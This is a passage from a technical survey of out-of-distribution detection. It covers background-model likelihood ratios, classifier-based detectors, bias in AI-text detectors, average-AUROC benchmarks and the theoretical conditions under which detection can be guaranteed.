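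### When a background model helps

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Resultant*, give a simple condition for when a background model improves on the plain likelihood. For any score $S$, define the gap as its average on in-distribution inputs minus its average on outliers:

$$G(S) = \mathbb{E}_P[S(x)] - \mathbb{E}_Q[S(x)].$$

If $r(x)$ is the density of the background model, the gap of the likelihood ratio is $G(\log p_\theta) - G(\log r)$, because averages add. The improvement over the plain likelihood is

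$$-G(\log r) = \mathbb{E}_Q[\log r(x)] - \mathbb{E}_P[\log r(x)].$$

A background model widens the gap exactly when it gives outliers a higher average log-likelihood than in-distribution inputs, which means that, used alone as a detector, it would tend to score outliers as more typical. For the complexity score, the condition is that outliers compress to fewer bits than in-distribution images.

A compressor doesn't depend on the training data, so swapping the in-distribution set and the outlier set only changes the sign of the improvement. Whatever PNG adds to the gap for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it takes away for SVHN against CIFAR-10. (The ratio to a trained background model is less symmetrical, since the swap also means training a new background model.)

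The condition concerns averages and doesn't determine the AUROC. Doubling the log-likelihood, for example, doubles the gap but leaves the ranking of inputs, and so the AUROC, unchanged. If the gap is wide, a detector can also lose part of it with little effect on the AUROC. With the variational autoencoder in *Resultant*, the complexity score raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.249 to 0.757, and with the two datasets swapped it lowered the AUROC only from 0.999 to 0.993. The drop was larger where the likelihood barely separated the datasets. With CelebA as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, the complexity score raised the AUROC from 0.278 to 0.759, but with the two swapped it lowered the AUROC from 0.572 to 0.507, close to chance.

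The trade-off is clearest for a detector based on an autoencoder with several layers of random codes. Its AUROC was 0.942 with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and SVHN as the outliers, but 0.347 with the two swapped, where the plain likelihood scores 0.999.

Li, Wang and colleagues want a detector that never does worse than the likelihood. Their detector replaces the standard Gaussian distribution over the autoencoder's codes with one fitted to the codes of the training images. It also adds a bonus that is largest for images of typical complexity and smaller for simpler or more complex ones. It matched or beat the likelihood on all ten dataset pairs in their main comparison, which were five "hard" pairs and the same five reversed.

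The claimed guarantee of improvement holds only if in-distribution images receive a higher average bonus than outliers. Outliers that all had exactly the typical complexity would violate this condition, because they would all receive the full bonus, while in-distribution images, whose complexity varies, would receive less on average. The detector also performs poorly on some ordinary photographs. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, its AUROC on traffic signs was 0.530.

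### Detectors built on classifiers

Most detectors in use start from a classifier rather than a generative model. They score an input by the classifier's confidence or by the position of the input's features, the internal numbers the last layer uses to compute the classes. Li and colleagues examined how much of the detection error comes from the features. For four networks trained on ImageNet, they trained an "oracle" and tested it on held-out examples. The oracle is a linear classifier trained on the features of both ImageNet images and the actual outliers, information that no real detector has.

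The oracle still made errors on the harder outlier sets, so some outliers are hard to tell from ImageNet images by their features. Larger networks reduce these errors slowly. Even for a very large network trained on images from across the internet, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 0.95. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is strictly true only for linear detectors, since a curved boundary might separate features that a flat one can't.

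For the two transformers among the four networks, choosing feature directions to suit the outliers closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis detector and the oracle. Directions chosen this way help on one set of outliers and hurt on others. The transformers' features contained the necessary information, but it could be located only by using the outliers.

The ranking of confidence scores also depends on the outliers. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet images, a detector using the largest class probability of a ResNet-50 accepted 77.4% of ImageNet-OOD images, and one using the entropy of the same probabilities accepted 82.0%. On Textures the order was reversed, with 66.2% for the largest probability and 52.2% for the entropy. Both scores fail on outliers that look like a clear case of a known class. On photographs of striped surfaces, one category of Textures, all the confidence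 scores were close to chance.

Detectors that rely on a classifier's uncertainty also flag many ordinary images. Some ImageNet photographs have several correct labels, for example because they show two objects, and a good classifier should be unsure about these. The AUROC for separating these multi-label images from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6, so uncertainty about the label is poor evidence that an image is out-of-distribution.

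Some researchers instead score the model's uncertainty about its own parameters, since this should be high for inputs far from the training data. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty also shrinks as the training set grows. With unlimited data it would vanish, and a detector based on it would find no outliers. Detection got worse when they trained a Bayesian last layer on more and more photographs of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks.

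It is sometimes unclear whether a missed outlier is a mistake. Li and colleagues tested a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution pairs, four confidence scores accepted 95.0% to 95.7% of the pairs from SNLI, a collection based on image captions, so they did no better than flagging pairs at random. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so someone who only wants to know whether the model can answer may want these pairs accepted. The scores also accepted 83% to 88% of the pairs from a question-answering collection, where the task is different.

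One can also train the classifier on examples of outliers, labelled as an extra class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the outlier class. It then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but was unreliable on hamsters and mice, which are more closely related to porcupines. Outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be unsure on an auxiliary set of images, is another way of choosing $Q$.

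Pre-training can unintentionally make some outliers easier to detect than others. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found a jump in AUROC on ImageNet-OOD among the most accurate ones. The best of these had been pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD is drawn. They had therefore already been trained on images like the outliers, so their scores on this set are weaker evidence of how well they detect outliers from elsewhere.

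Typicality tests on generative models also depend on the choice of features. Under $N(0,I)$ in many dimensions, the origin has a highly atypical length, but Li and colleagues point out that the average of its coordinates is typical. The vector of all ones has a typical length but a highly atypical average, and $P$ gives no reason to prefer one measure over the other.

### Rankings that change with the model and the shift

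*No True State-of-the-Art? OOD Detection Methods Are Inconsistent Across Datasets* is a 2021 paper by Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues. Li and colleagues cite it for the view that detectors may have to be tailored to specific kinds of shift.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) looked for a pattern in this inconsistency by comparing scores on convolutional networks and vision transformers trained on four image sets. They sorted the outlier sets into near, middle and far by their distance from the training set, which they measured with CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common space. SVHN, for instance, is at middle distance from CIFAR-10 but far from TinyImageNet. They report every group of scores that a statistical test can't distinguish from the best.

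On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best on near outliers, and scores based on feature geometry were more competitive on more distant ones. On fine-tuned transformers, the leading scores mostly measured how much of an input's features lay outside the directions common in the training data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also cite a benchmark of 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network, trained in different ways, in which no detector was best for every version.

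Part of this dependence is predictable. In a thoroughly trained classifier, the features of each class tend to bunch tightly around their average, a pattern called neural collapse. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured the degree of collapse in eight ways and trained a simple predictor to turn the measurements into a shortlist of promising detectors. They fitted the predictor on VGG-13 and applied it to ResNet-18, a different architecture. The performance gap to the best available detector was 55% to 80% smaller for the best detector on each shortlist than for the strongest single detector used throughout.

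This doesn't contradict the impossibility argument, even though the predictor is given no outliers for the new network. It learned which detectors are competitive from results on outlier sets for the first architecture, so its training labels already contained information about outliers. The measure of success also favors the predictor, because a shortlist counts as good if any detector on it is good, while the rival gets a single attempt. Adding detectors to the list can therefore never lower its score. A user would still need some idea of the outliers to choose a detector from the list.

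### Formal essays and a missing denominator

Detectors of AI-written text make a related mistake with the in-distribution side of the ratio. Here human writing is $P$ and machine writing is $Q$, and the best test flags a text when

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{AI})}{p(x \mid \text{human})}$$

is large. Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, argues that scores based on predictability keep only a stand-in for the numerator, the probability that a language model gives to the text, and drop the denominator. Density thresholding leaves out the outliers' density, while these detectors leave out the density of ordinary human text. They therefore flag whatever is predictable, whether or not people also write that way.

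Careful human prose is predictable, and detectors can mistake it for AI writing. A detector that Smirnov fine-tuned gave the median formal essay by native English speakers a 99.5% probability of being AI-written. The public detector chatgpt-detector-roberta flagged 56% of formal essays at a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms. A stated false alarm rate means little unless we know whose writing it applies to.

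The results on machine text depend just as much on the sample. Raising a language model's temperature setting makes it choose improbable words more often. Smirnov's detector gave AI text an average score of 0.92 at low temperature and 0.07 at high temperature. The detector therefore looks excellent if tested only on low-temperature text, but it rates high-temperature text as more human than the essayists' writing.

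To isolate the effect of the denominator, Smirnov compared scores on formal and informal human writing. An AUROC of 0.5 here means that neither style tends to score as more machine-like, and a higher value means that formal writing does. The plain probability under a language model scored 0.675. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, which compare the text's probability with what one would expect locally, scored 0.328 and 0.454. Fast-DetectGPT's value means that it tends to score informal writing as more machine-like. When Smirnov moved gradually from the plain probability to the normalised form, which restores the denominator, the excess flagging of formal writers fell steadily to zero.

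Trained detectors are harder to correct. Smirnov split a fine-tuned detector's score into the part that follows predictability, which the network had already learned before fine-tuning, and the part that fine-tuning added. On text from AI models absent from the training data, the first part alone had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.86 and the second only 0.55 to 0.60. The first part is also the one that flags formal writers. Smirnov tried six kinds of correction, and none removed the excess flagging while keeping the ability to detect unfamiliar models. At a threshold that caught 90% of the text from unfamiliar models, one detector flagged 69% of the formal human writing from a different collection, but only 13% when the human writing came from the same domain.

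Smirnov also reports a rank correlation of −0.85 between fairness to formal writers and detection of unfamiliar models among 56 deployed detectors. That figure probably overstates the conflict, because the comparison excludes 20 detectors that did badly on both measures, and excluding such cases tends to create a negative correlation. No detector was both fair and general, but one came close, reaching 0.995 on unfamiliar models and missing the fairness cutoff of 0.5 by less than 0.005. The evidence from splitting a detector into its parts is stronger, and it fits the theory, since a detector trained on some AI models has learned about one $Q$ and a new model is a different $Q$.

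### What an average AUROC measures

Benchmarks usually summarise a detector by its average AUROC over several outlier sets. Since the AUROC is a probability over random pairs of inputs, for outlier sets $Q_1, \dots, Q_m$,

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{AUROC}(P, Q_i) = \text{AUROC}\Big(P,\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} Q_i\Big).$$

The average AUROC is exactly the AUROC against a single outlier distribution that picks a set at random and then an image from it. Choi and colleagues build this mixture with 1,000 images from each set and report the result as "overall" performance. This result measures performance against outliers in the proportions chosen for the benchmark.

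With the nine sets in the Fashion-MNIST table, small changes to the mixture can make any of the three scores the winner.

| Outlier sets included | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Complexity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.819 |
| Without LSUN and noise | 0.816 | 0.812 | 0.911 |
| Without SVHN and constant images | 0.825 | 0.959 | 0.768 |

In the corresponding list for CIFAR-10, five of the nine outlier sets (MNIST, KMNIST, NotMNIST, Omniglot and Fashion-MNIST) consist of greyscale images of characters or clothes. A rule that flags any image without colour would detect nearly all of these but would be useless against LSUN scenes.

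The individual rows are therefore more useful than the average to someone with a particular application in mind. An engineer whose camera sometimes fails by sending a blank frame can look at the row for constant images, where the complexity score is perfect and the likelihood ratio is worse than chance. If the camera fails by sending static, the likelihood ratio is the better choice, as the row for noise shows.

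## Assumptions under which detection can be guaranteed

Guaranteeing that a detector will work requires an assumption about the outliers. The weakest useful assumption limits where they can occur, for example by requiring that they never fall inside the support of $P$. A more specific assumption restricts their distribution $Q$ to a family of distributions. Unlabelled inputs from deployment or a collection of stand-in outliers can also replace part of the assumption.

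### How many samples a guarantee takes

A task is PAC learnable (for "probably approximately correct") if some algorithm, given enough samples, has at least a $1-\delta$ chance of finding a rule whose accuracy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best one available. The number of samples may depend on $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, but not on the distribution they come from.

Suppose a sensor's normal readings fill an unbroken interval with unknown ends, and faulty readings always fall outside it. A detector trained only on normal readings accepts everything between the smallest and largest it has seen. It never misses a fault, but it raises false alarms on normal readings beyond those extremes. For the false alarm rate to exceed 5%, more than 2.5% of the distribution $P$ of normal readings must lie beyond the sample's range at one end or the other. The chance that $n$ independent readings all miss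 the lowest 2.5% is $0.975^n$, and it is the same for the highest 2.5%. At $n = 146$ the two chances add up to just under 5%. So 146 readings are enough for 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is at most 5%, whatever the shape of $P$ within the interval.

Now suppose that normal readings come in an unknown number of separate clusters, and the builder knows only that faults are always more than 1 unit away from any possible normal reading. The learner can accept everything within 1 unit of a reading it has seen, which again lets no fault through. But if $P$ spreads evenly over 1,000 narrow clusters that are far apart, it takes about 3,000 readings to bring the false alarm rate down to 5%, and with a million clusters it takes about three million. No sample size fixed in advance is enough for every $P$, but the learner can keep collecting readings until it flags few enough fresh ones. Theorists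 call this non-uniform learnability, as opposed to uniform learnability, where one sample size is enough for every $P$.

### Outliers outside the support of P

Fang and colleagues require a detector to come close to the best possible one for every allowed pair of $P$ and $Q$, and for every share of outliers among the test inputs. Overlap between $P$ and $Q$ makes this impossible. If $P$ is uniform from 0 to 1 and $Q$ is uniform from 0.5 to 1.5, a value of 0.7 is equally likely under both. The best detector flags it when outliers make up more than half of the test inputs and accepts it when they make up less, but the learner doesn't know the share of outliers.

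This definition is demanding. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, by Garov and Chaudhuri, assumes the learner is told the share of outliers, and points out that learning is then possible for some overlapping pairs of inlier and outlier distributions.

Ruling out overlap is not enough either. Suppose a learner doesn't know whether $P$ is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, with all outliers outside it, or picks at random from a very long list of numbers in the interval, with other numbers in the interval as outliers. To handle the first case, the learner must accept nearly the whole interval after some finite number of samples. That many samples from a long enough list look just like uniform samples, so in the second case the learner also accepts nearly the whole interval, including nearly all the outliers. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that disjoint supports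 alone don't allow even non-uniform learning, because any finite sample is compatible with infinitely many pairs of $P$ and $Q$. They then examine what further assumptions are needed.

| Assumption added to disjoint supports | Detector that works | Sample size fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | – |
| Outliers farther than a known distance $\tau$ from the support of $P$ | Accept inputs within $\tau$ of a sample | Only if the support of $P$ has a known maximum size |
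| Smooth density for $P$ or for $Q$, with known constants | Accept high density, or small balls around samples | Only if the support of $P$ has a known maximum size |
| Convex support for $P$, one dimension | Accept the range of the samples | Yes |
| Convex support for $P$, two or more dimensions | None | – |
| Convex support and a density for $P$ | Accept the convex hull of the samples | No, in two or more dimensions |

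A smoothness constant limits how fast a density can rise from zero. If $Q$ is smooth, few outliers can lie very close to a point that $P$ produces, so small balls around the samples are safe to accept. If $P$ is smooth, its density must be low near any outlier, so the learner can estimate the density and accept only where it is high. This is density thresholding with a guarantee, and uniform outliers no longer make it fail because outliers must lie outside the support of $P$.

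A convex region contains the straight line between any two of its points. The convex hull of the samples is the smallest convex region containing them all, so if $P$ has a convex support that is disjoint from the outliers' support, the hull contains no outliers. But it can leave out nearly all of $P$. Garov and Chaudhuri give the example of a distribution with most of its probability on the edge of a disc and a little inside. The hull of any finite sample touches the edge only at the sampled points, so it misses almost all of the probability there. In their list of contributions, they say that convex, disjoint supports are enough, but their Theorem 8 shows that this is false in two or more dimensions. $P$ also needs a density, so that it can't put probability on an edge, which has no volume.

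The guarantees are much weaker in high dimensions than the table suggests. Take $N(0,I)$ in 3,072 dimensions, cut off at radius 60 so that the support is a ball, and draw 50,000 samples. A new input has length about 55. The samples' coordinates along the direction of that input are standard normal, and the largest is about 4. The new input therefore lies far outside the hull, and the detector flags practically everything $P$ produces. It would take more than $10^{600}$ draws to get one sample as far out in that direction as the new input. The detector for distant outliers has a similar problem. If $P$ fills a ball of radius $2\tau$ in $d$ dimensions, covering it takes at least $2^d$ balls of radius $\tau$, and the detector needs a sample for each. At $d = 30$ that is more than a billion samples.

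Fang and colleagues find three other conditions that allow learning. The first is that the set of possible inputs is finite. Image files meet this condition, but there are $2^{24576}$ possible CIFAR-sized images, so the guarantee is useless in practice. In the simplest setting, the guarantee also requires a class of detectors that contains almost every way of dividing the inputs into accepted and flagged.

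The second condition limits $P$ to a finite list of candidates. Learning is then possible exactly when each candidate has a single detector that is nearly the best both at accepting that $P$ and at flagging every $Q$ allowed with it. The samples are needed only to identify the true $P$, because each candidate already has such a detector.

The third condition requires that an equal mixture of $P$ and $Q$ have a density between $1/b$ and $b$ over the whole input space, and that some available detector make no errors. The supports of $P$ and $Q$ then can't overlap, so $q(x)$ must lie between $2/b$ and $2b$ wherever $Q$ occurs. $Q$ therefore covers all of the input space outside the support of $P$, and its density there varies by at most a factor of $b^2$, which is a looser version of the uniform assumption.

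Fang and colleagues conclude that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm". They regard detecting outliers that resemble the training data, such as CIFAR-100 images for a CIFAR-10 model, as an open theoretical question.

For all these guarantees, a user can check on held-out data whether the detector accepts too little of $P$, but can't tell from the training data whether outliers will come closer than $\tau$ or appear inside the convex support, because the training data look the same either way.

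### The worst outlier in a limited family

If outliers can fall inside the support of $P$, detection can be guaranteed only by restricting which distributions $Q$ can be. In *Optimal Single-Class Classification Strategies* (2006), El-Yaniv and Nisenson presented an early version of their game between a learner and an adversary, and asked when rejecting the least probable inputs is the learner's best strategy. They could find no formal justification in the literature for this strategy, which nearly every method used.

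Low-density rejection provably has the best worst-case power among non-randomised detectors, provided the family of possible $Q$s doesn't favour common inputs. If the family contains a $Q$ that produces a common input $k$ more often than a rare input $j$, it must also contain one with the probabilities of $j$ and $k$ swapped, or one that favours $j$ even more. If two inputs are equally common under $P$, swapping their probabilities in any $Q$ in the family must give another $Q$ in the family.

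The proof swaps inputs one pair at a time. Suppose a detector flags $k$ and accepts the rarer $j$. Flagging $j$ instead of $k$ reduces false alarms. It doesn't lower the worst-case power, because for any $Q$ in the family, the family also contains a distribution whose samples the old detector flags no more often than the new detector flags samples from $Q$.

When the condition fails, low-density rejection can be the wrong choice. El-Yaniv and Nisenson give an example in which $P$ produces three inputs with probabilities 0.06, 0.09 and 0.85. With a false alarm rate of at most 10%, the detector can flag the first or the second but not both. Low-density rejection flags the first because it is the rarest. If $Q$ produces the inputs with probabilities 0.01, 0.02 and 0.97, this detects 1% of the draws from $Q$, while flagging the second detects 2%. Flagging the second is better for every $Q$ that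 produces it more often than the first.

An optimal detector may also have no useful worst-case guarantee. The family of all distributions satisfies the condition, but every detector that doesn't randomise, including the optimal one, has a worst-case power of zero against that family.

A positive guarantee requires a tighter restriction, such as a minimum for the divergence $D(Q\|P)$. Suppose $P$ produces inputs $a$ and $b$ with probability 0.04 each and $c$ with probability 0.92, the false alarm rate may not exceed 5%, and $D(Q\|P)$ is at least 1 nat. A detector that doesn't randomise can flag $a$ or $b$ but not both, so the adversary can produce only the unflagged one and reduce the power to zero. A detector that flags $a$ and $b$ each with probability 0.625 also has a false alarm rate of 5%. The adversary then does best by producing $a$ (or $b$) about 51% of the time and $c$ otherwise,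 which makes the divergence 1 nat. The detector catches $0.51 \times 0.625$, or about 32%, of these outliers.

El-Yaniv and Nisenson prove that the adversary never needs more than two inputs, one rare and one common, so the learner can find the best strategy by linear programming. In their simulations with 50 possible inputs, randomised detectors did much better than deterministic ones until the required divergence became large, though both were ineffective when it was small.

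This approach gives the builder a number, such as 32%, that holds for every $Q$ in the family. However, the builder has to supply the minimum divergence, and samples from $P$ give no information about it. Randomising is also awkward in practice, since the same input may pass today and fail tomorrow. The divergence doesn't depend on the coordinates, whereas low-density rejection does when the inputs are continuous, because El-Yaniv and Nisenson define it there using minimum-volume sets.

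### Unlabelled inputs from deployment

A builder who can't describe the outliers may still be able to collect an unlabelled stream of inputs that includes some. As the discussion of batches explained, a classifier that separates known samples of $P$ from the stream ranks inputs by $p(x)/q(x)$, whatever $Q$ is, if the stream contains any outliers.

The cost depends on the share $\pi$ of outliers in the stream. Blanchard and colleagues bound how far the resulting detector's miss rate can exceed the best possible one. Let $L$ be the classifier's excess error when it separates $P$ from the stream, and let the false alarm rate be at most $\alpha + \varepsilon$. Then

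$$\text{excess miss rate} \le \frac{L + (1-\pi)\,\varepsilon}{\pi}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0$, an excess error of one percentage point can reduce power by 2 percentage points if half the stream consists of outliers, and by 50 if 2% does. Since $L$ shrinks roughly in proportion to the inverse square root of the sample size, the same guarantee requires about four times as much data when $\pi$ is halved.

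Their experiments on 18 standard datasets show the same dependence. The table gives AUROCs for two of the datasets, which have 60 and 5 features. For the last column, they added uniformly distributed artificial points to the stream, as many as there were inputs.

| Dataset | Outliers in the stream | Density of $P$ alone | $P$ against the stream | $P$ against the stream and uniform points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
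| Splice (60 features) | 50% | 0.415 | 0.935 | 0.905 |
| | 10% | 0.415 | 0.630 | 0.518 |
| | 0% | 0.415 | 0.523 | 0.447 |
| Thyroid (5 features) | 50% | 0.985 | 0.966 | 0.964 |
| | 10% | 0.985 | 0.786 | 0.884 |
| | 0% | 0.985 | 0.590 | 0.852 |

Density does worse than chance on Splice, and using the stream corrects this, but on Thyroid density already works and the stream only adds noise. The Thyroid stream had about 37 inputs, so it contained at most four outliers when the outlier rate was 10%. Over all 18 datasets, the stream method ranked well ahead of density when half the stream consisted of outliers, and well behind it at 10%. The uniform points limit the damage on Thyroid because they restore the assumption of uniform outliers, which suits that dataset but not Splice.

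The method needs the stream to contain outliers, and data can establish that it does, because Blanchard and colleagues derive a lower confidence bound on the outlier proportion $\pi$. They also prove that no useful upper bound holds for all distributions. For example, a stream that is 90% $P$ and 10% $Q$ is also 80% $P$ and 20% $Q'$, where $Q'$ is an even mixture of $P$ and $Q$. Data can therefore never show that the stream is free of outliers. The method also needs next month's outliers to resemble this month's, which data cannot show either.

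### Drift and outliers can produce the same stream

If $P$ has drifted since the builder collected the known samples, the classifier will detect the drift as well as the outliers. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Balachandran, derives a limit on power in this situation from two hypothetical worlds.

With a false alarm rate of 5%, the tail is the 5% of inputs from $P$ that look most anomalous. In world B, $P$ hasn't changed, but 20% of the stream is outliers that look exactly like the tail. In world A there are no outliers, but $P$ has drifted so that tail inputs have become more common. In both worlds the tail makes up $0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 = 24\%$ of the stream, and the streams are otherwise identical, so any detector without labels must treat them alike.

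In world A every tail input is in-distribution, so a detector that keeps its false alarm rate to 5% can flag at most 5 of every 24. In world B the outliers look like all the other tail inputs, so the detector catches at most the same fraction of them:

$$\kappa = \frac{\alpha}{\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)} = \frac{0.05}{0.2 + 0.05 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.05}{0.24} \approx 0.21.$$

Someone with labels could flag the whole tail in world B and catch every outlier at a 5% false alarm rate. The ceiling falls as outliers become more common, from 0.34 at $\pi = 0.1$ to 0.21 here. In Blanchard and colleagues' setting, by contrast, a larger share of outliers makes detection easier, because a clean sample from the current $P$ makes it possible to see what the outliers have added.

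If outliers make up at most a known share $\pi_{\max}$ of the stream, a detector can keep its false alarm rate at or below $\alpha$ without any assumption about what outliers look like. It does this by flagging only the most anomalous $\alpha(1-\pi_{\max})$ of the stream, which is 4% when $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\pi_{\max} = 0.2$. At least 80% of the stream is in-distribution, so even if every flagged input were a false alarm, the false alarm rate would be at most 4/80, or 5%. But if outliers do make up 20% of the stream, the detector catches at most 4/20 of them, however obvious they are.

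Balachandran also estimates the share of outliers from the stream. This gives more power, but the estimate is safe only if drift distorts the scores more than ordinary-looking outliers do, which nobody can verify without labels. In tests with at most 10% outliers and a target false alarm rate of 10%, a threshold set on training data had a false alarm rate of 19.4%. The corrected threshold had a rate of 4.2% and kept about two thirds of the power that labels would have allowed, so the method works well on benchmark outliers.

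Detectors that label the stream themselves can do much worse. Some add the most suspicious inputs to a memory of outliers and score later inputs against it. When outliers were rare and arrived in bursts, more than 90% of the inputs in such a memory were in-distribution, and the AUROC was on average 0.163 lower than that of the same detector without updates.

### Stand-in outliers

A builder without a stream can train on an auxiliary set of images instead. Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks and others proposed in 2018, fine-tunes a classifier to assign equal probability to every class on these images. The detector then flags inputs for which no class has a high probability. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant disease classifiers, describes the aim as learning cues that carry over to outliers absent from training.

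A simple inequality shows when this has to work. Let $R$ be the distribution of the auxiliary images, with density $r$, and let $A$ be the region that the detector accepts. If $q(x) \le c\,r(x)$ for every $x$, then

$$Q(A) = \int_A q(x)\,dx \;\le\; c\int_A r(x)\,dx = c\,R(A),$$

so the miss rate on the real outliers is at most $c$ times the miss rate on the auxiliary images. This holds for any detector, however its builder trained it. If no kind of image is more than ten times as common under $Q$ as in the auxiliary set, a 1% miss rate there guarantees at most 10% on $Q$. But suppose the auxiliary set covers 1,000 subjects equally and $Q$ consists of just one of them. Then $c$ is 1,000, and a 1% miss rate on the auxiliary set leaves room to miss every outlier. If $Q$ produces images that the auxiliary set can't contain, there is no guarantee at all.

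If the auxiliary set is static, $c$ is about $2^{15360}$ for photographs that a good model encodes in 3 bits per dimension. No experiment could measure a miss rate on static small enough to offset a $c$ that large.

A user can measure the miss rate on held-out auxiliary images but not $c$, because $c$ depends on $Q$. This is why Fang and colleagues call access to outliers during training a strong assumption, and why *GAFD-CC* (2025) links the success of such methods to how representative the auxiliary data are. When Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with outlier exposure, detection improved on most of their sets of unfamiliar classes but not on MNIST, probably because handwritten digits are very different from natural photographs.

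Outlier exposure also reduced the classifier's accuracy, by more than 10% under covariate shifts. Li and colleagues attribute this to the training, which teaches the network to be uncertain about a wide range of images.
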